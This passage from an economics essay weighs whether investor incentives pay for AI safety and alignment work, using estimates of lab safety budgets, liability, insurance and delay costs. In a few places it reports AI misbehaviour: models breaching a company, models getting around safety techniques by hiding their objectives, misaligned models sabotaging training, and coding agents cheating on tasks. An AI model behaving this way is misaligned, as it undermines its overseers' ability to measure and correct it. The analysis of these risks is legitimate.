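For companies with many incidents, d is better understood as the number of incidents a programme prevents each year, which can be more than one. If a $3 trillion company prevents five minor failures a year, each of which would have cost it 0.01% of its value, or $300 million, it gains $1.5 billion a year. No event study could detect a loss of 0.01%, so frequent small failures may give large companies a stronger incentive than the share-price evidence can show.

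### What labs spend on safety

No leading lab seems to publish a complete safety budget in dollars. The most useful figure comes from Anthropic, where safety work took about 6% of the computing used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes how a lab divides its computing power as one of three ways to track AI development inside it. The 6% figure covers one week at one company, leaves out salaries, and depends on what Anthropic counts as safety work.

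Converting the 6% into dollars takes some guesswork. A chart in R&D World puts Anthropic's research and development spending at $9.74 billion in the first half of 2026, or about $19.5 billion a year. If safety work took 6% of all research and development spending, not just 6% of computing, it would cost about $1.2 billion a year.

Anthropic's total computing bill gives a rough upper limit for the computing part of alignment work. Josh You of the research group Epoch AI estimates that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year (*Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*). Six per cent of that is $2.4 billion. The true figure must be lower, because the $40 billion also pays for running models for customers.

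Headcounts suggest a smaller effort. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, the Bloomberg columnist Olson (2026) roughly estimated that everyone focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. If that means 300 people at $1 million a year each, staff would cost $300 million a year, excluding computing costs.

OpenAI says its new safety monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. On $10 billion of computing a year, that would be $2 billion. The figure covers watching models as they work, but not research into making them behave better. In August 2026, a month after admitting that its models had breached Hugging Face, OpenAI was introducing the monitoring and had paused some training of its most advanced models. A fall in its own share price can't have prompted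 these steps, because it had no listed shares.

Anthropic was briefly worth more than $2 trillion when it listed. For a $2 trillion company, a $1.2 billion programme that lowers the yearly chance of an incident by 10 percentage points pays for itself only if an incident permanently lowers the company's value by at least 0.6%, slightly above the top of the range for cyberattacks. If the loss were 0.3%, shareholders would gain only $600 million, half the programme's cost. If these guesses are roughly right, Anthropic has other reasons for its spending, such as better products or its founders' beliefs about AI.

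A programme can also pay for itself overall even if its last part doesn't. Suppose the first $500 million lowers the chance of an incident by 8 points and the next $700 million lowers it by 2 more. If an incident causes a 1% loss, the first part saves shareholders an expected $1.6 billion and the second only $400 million. A company that cared only about its share price would stop after the first $500 million.

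### When delay costs more than prevention gains

Safety work can also delay a product, and the lost profit counts against it:

net gain = d × c × V − cost of the programme − cost of the delay

Anthropic's revenue was running at about $81 billion a year at the end of October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). That is almost $1.6 billion a week, but the company could keep selling its existing models while it delayed the next one. If the new model would raise revenue by a fifth, and half of the extra revenue would be profit, each week of delay would cost about $160 million in profit.

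If an incident costs 1% of a $2 trillion company's value, the 10-point reduction is worth $2 billion a year. After paying $1.2 billion for the programme, shareholders have $800 million left, enough to cover a delay of five weeks. If an incident costs only 0.1%, the reduction is worth $200 million. That wouldn't cover the programme, and even if the programme were free, $200 million would cover little more than a week of delay.

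Losing customers for good is the larger danger. In the 1% case, prevention is worth 0.1% of the company's value each year. If a delay lets competitors permanently take business worth another 0.1%, it cancels a full year's gain. In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, Mills (2026) reports industry insiders' view that the race for AI supremacy may be impossible to reconcile with safety. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the scientific evidence, warns that companies that invest heavily in reducing risk may fall behind those that prioritize speed.

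If competitors had to wait too, customers would have nowhere better to go, and each company would lose only the profit from the weeks of delay. An industry-wide rule can therefore let companies afford a precaution that none of them would take alone.

Safeguards can reduce sales even when they don't delay a release. In September 2026, OpenAI warned that safeguards on its new Astra model might mistake legitimate work for misuse and slow or stop it. At about the same time, Anthropic told customers that its new models would interrupt medical and biology questions 85% less often, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Fewer interruptions don't necessarily mean less safety, because a more accurate filter also stops fewer harmless requests. But customers notice false alarms, while they rarely learn about the disasters a filter prevents.

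A lab can get computing power for safety research without delaying its models by taking it from customers instead of from the research that improves those models. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, compares the two options in a theoretical model of a period of very fast AI progress. In the model, taking the power from customers, mostly early in the period, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 25% to 14%, or from 75% to 51% if the initial risk is higher. This works almost as well as the best of the tested rules that also slow research.

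These results depend on assumptions about how much safety research achieves, which nobody knows. Gan's model also assumes that the choice is made by a regulator that wants to prevent catastrophe. A lab acting alone would have to turn away paying customers. If Anthropic's computers were fully used, withdrawing 5% of the capacity that serves customers would reduce its revenue by about $4 billion a year, twice what the 10-point reduction is worth.

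### A harm ten times the company's value

Shareholders have limited liability, so they can lose the value of their shares but do not have to pay the company's remaining debts. This means that c cannot be more than 100%, however much damage an AI system causes.

Suppose a company worth $3 trillion is deciding whether to release a powerful model early. The release has a 99% chance of going well and adding $60 billion to the company's value, and a 1% chance of causing $30 trillion of harm to other people and bankrupting the company.

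- Shareholders expect to gain 99% × $60 billion, or $59.4 billion, and to lose 1% × $3 trillion, or $30 billion. On balance, they gain $29.4 billion.
- Counting everyone, the expected harm is 1% × $30 trillion, or $300 billion. After subtracting the $59.4 billion gain, the release makes the world about $240 billion worse off.

The release is good for shareholders and terrible for everyone else. If the company could halve the chance of disaster by spending $40 billion on safety, it would prevent $150 billion of expected harm but save shareholders only $15 billion, so they would refuse. If the company expected lawsuits to cost it a fifth of its value instead of all of it, shareholders would save only $3 billion.

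Legal scholars call a company judgment-proof when it has too little money to compensate its victims fully. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) cites studies of environmental damage that found strong evidence of judgment-proof behavior by companies. Much smaller harms can make a young company judgment-proof. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) describes start-ups that sell legal advice from AI systems, have limited funds, and often use their terms of service to limit what customers can claim.

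A company may also avoid paying for harm even when it could easily afford to. The *International AI Safety Report* points out that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are spread over many people, appear late or are hard to trace to their source. Anthropic's prospectus, the document that describes the company to investors before it sells shares, illustrates how investors' losses differ from everyone else's. It has 69,800 words on risks to investors and little on risks to the public, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026). Securities law requires this focus on investors, but Chakravorti thinks AI companies should have to write a second prospectus for everyone else.

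One lab's failure can also hurt its rivals. The data breaches in Kamiya and colleagues' study lowered competitors' shares by 0.37%. If an AI failure did the same to competitors worth $10 trillion in total, they would lose $37 billion. A $3 trillion company responsible for the failure would lose less, $30 billion, if its own shares fell 1%, and it has no financial reason to prevent its competitors' loss. Sometimes competitors gain instead because customers switch to them. Index funds that own all the labs would bear the combined loss, so they have a better reason to want precautions than the owners of any single lab.

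Extinction is the extreme case. US government agencies value preventing one death at more than $10 million. On that basis, lowering everyone's risk of death by 0.1 percentage points is worth $10,000 per person, or about $3.4 trillion for the US population. The same reduction is worth $3 billion to the shareholders of a $3 trillion company, less than a thousandth as much. The Stanford economist Charles Jones has estimated how much society should spend to reduce such risks, and Gilson (2026) describes his estimates as "really big".

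Limited liability doesn't remove the incentive, though. Suppose investors believed Gan's more optimistic case, in which safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe from 25% to 14%. If a catastrophe would make a $2 trillion company worthless, that reduction would be worth $220 billion to its shareholders, many times what any lab spends on safety. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. If shareholders aren't asking for far more safety spending, they may think the danger is much smaller than Amodei does, doubt that the spending would help, or expect another lab to cause the disaster if theirs doesn't.

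Anthropic's managers have some freedom to spend more than shareholders would choose. The company is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects, and a trust with no financial stake can elect a majority of its board (Anthropic, *Form S-1*, 2026). But outsiders have little power to enforce this duty, because only shareholders can sue over it in Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated. Anthropic also has to fund any extra spending, and it made an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Nolan, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026).

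### Reliable products can pay for alignment work

Customer demand, rather than any penalty, is the strongest reason to expect companies to pay for alignment work. Customers want AI systems that do what they are asked, and some alignment research helps companies build them. In 2022, OpenAI researchers trained a language model on people's ratings of its answers, a technique that grew partly out of alignment research. People preferred its answers to those of a model more than 100 times larger without this training.

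If alignment work raised Anthropic's revenue by 1%, the company would take in about $800 million more a year. It would spend some of that on serving the extra customers, but it could still gain more this way than by preventing incidents that cost 0.3% of its value. An event study of failures would not measure this benefit.

Customers do not necessarily pay for restraint, however. Anthropic refused to let the American government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The company warns in its prospectus that the dispute could lead other customers to delay or cancel purchases, according to Nolan. A company that limits what its models will do may win some customers and lose others, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

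### Can liability and insurance raise the penalty?

Courts and regulators can increase a company's loss from an AI failure by making it pay for more of the harm. Suppose a failure causes $60 billion of harm and a $3 trillion company expects to pay for only 5% of it. The company would lose $3 billion, or 0.1% of its value, so lowering the annual chance of the failure by 10 percentage points is worth $300 million a year. If it had to pay for all the harm, it would lose 2% of its value, and the same reduction would be worth $6 billion a year.

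More liability doesn't always produce more safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a developer that supplies an AI system to another company, which builds a product with it. Making the developer liable gives both companies more reason to prevent accidents, but it also lowers their profits, which leaves them less money for safety. Which effect is larger depends on how the costs of accidents work.

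*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes reducing liability to attract developers to a system of private oversight. Developers that joined would be protected from lawsuits over what users do with their models, but they would still be liable for harm from their own use of the models and under other laws, such as those on consumer protection. The protection would weaken their financial reason to prevent misuse, so the result would depend on how strict the private overseers were.

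Fines are simpler but often small compared with the value of an AI company. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide yearly revenue for developers of general-purpose models. A company worth $2 trillion with yearly revenue of $81 billion would face a maximum fine of about $2.4 billion, or 0.12% of its value. Lowering the yearly chance of that fine by 10 percentage points would be worth about $240 million a year, a fifth of the estimated cost of Anthropic's safety work.

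Insurance can give a company more reason to reduce risk when it is too small to pay for the damage it might do. Suppose a company worth $50 billion has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $500 billion of harm. Its shareholders' expected loss is $50 million a year, because they can't lose more than $50 billion. An insurer that covered the whole harm would charge at least $500 million a year. Halving the risk would save the insured company $250 million a year in premiums, whereas without insurance it would reduce shareholders' expected loss by $25 million.

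*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* explains that the law has to require this insurance, because a company gains nothing by insuring itself against claims it would never pay. The insurer must also be able to tell careful companies from careless ones and charge them different premiums, since otherwise a company saves nothing on its premium by being careful.

Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the entire insurance industry might not have enough money to cover a catastrophic AI incident, Nolan reports. A shared fund like the American nuclear industry's could partly solve this problem. After a serious accident at any American nuclear plant, every operator has to contribute to the fund, which gives each one a reason to care about the others' safety. But the fund is also limited, so it doesn't cover the most extreme losses.

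### Which alignment work would investors pay for?

Investors have the clearest reason to pay for work on frequent failures that customers notice. This work includes making models more accurate, keeping AI agents within their instructions and protecting customers' data. Investors also have a reason to pay for filters against misuse that would lead to lawsuits.

A lab also needs to trust the models it uses internally. Anthropic says in its prospectus that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research. It warns that a misaligned model could introduce weaknesses into its systems or into the training of later models. Monitoring these models protects the company's property, so it may be worth paying for even if no outsider sues.

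The incentive is much weaker for research on dangers that have not yet caused losses, such as a model that behaves well in tests while concealing other aims. The prospectus says that Anthropic's models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that the company may become less able to measure their alignment as a result. Customers can't see whether a lab has solved this problem, and a competitor that ignores it may release a product that seems just as good. Some of the research will still pay for itself, since a method for detecting hidden aims might also catch a coding agent that cheats on its task.

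Share prices also give companies little reason to prevent disinformation or the concentration of power, harms that are nearly absent from their filings. Investors also would not pay for long delays unless competitors had to wait too.

Research that a lab shares with its competitors is undervalued too. Suppose a new way of detecting deception costs $500 million to develop and would save each of five labs $200 million. The method is worth $1 billion to the five labs together, but any one of them would lose $300 million by paying for it alone. The labs would have to split the cost, or someone else, such as a government or charity, would have to pay.
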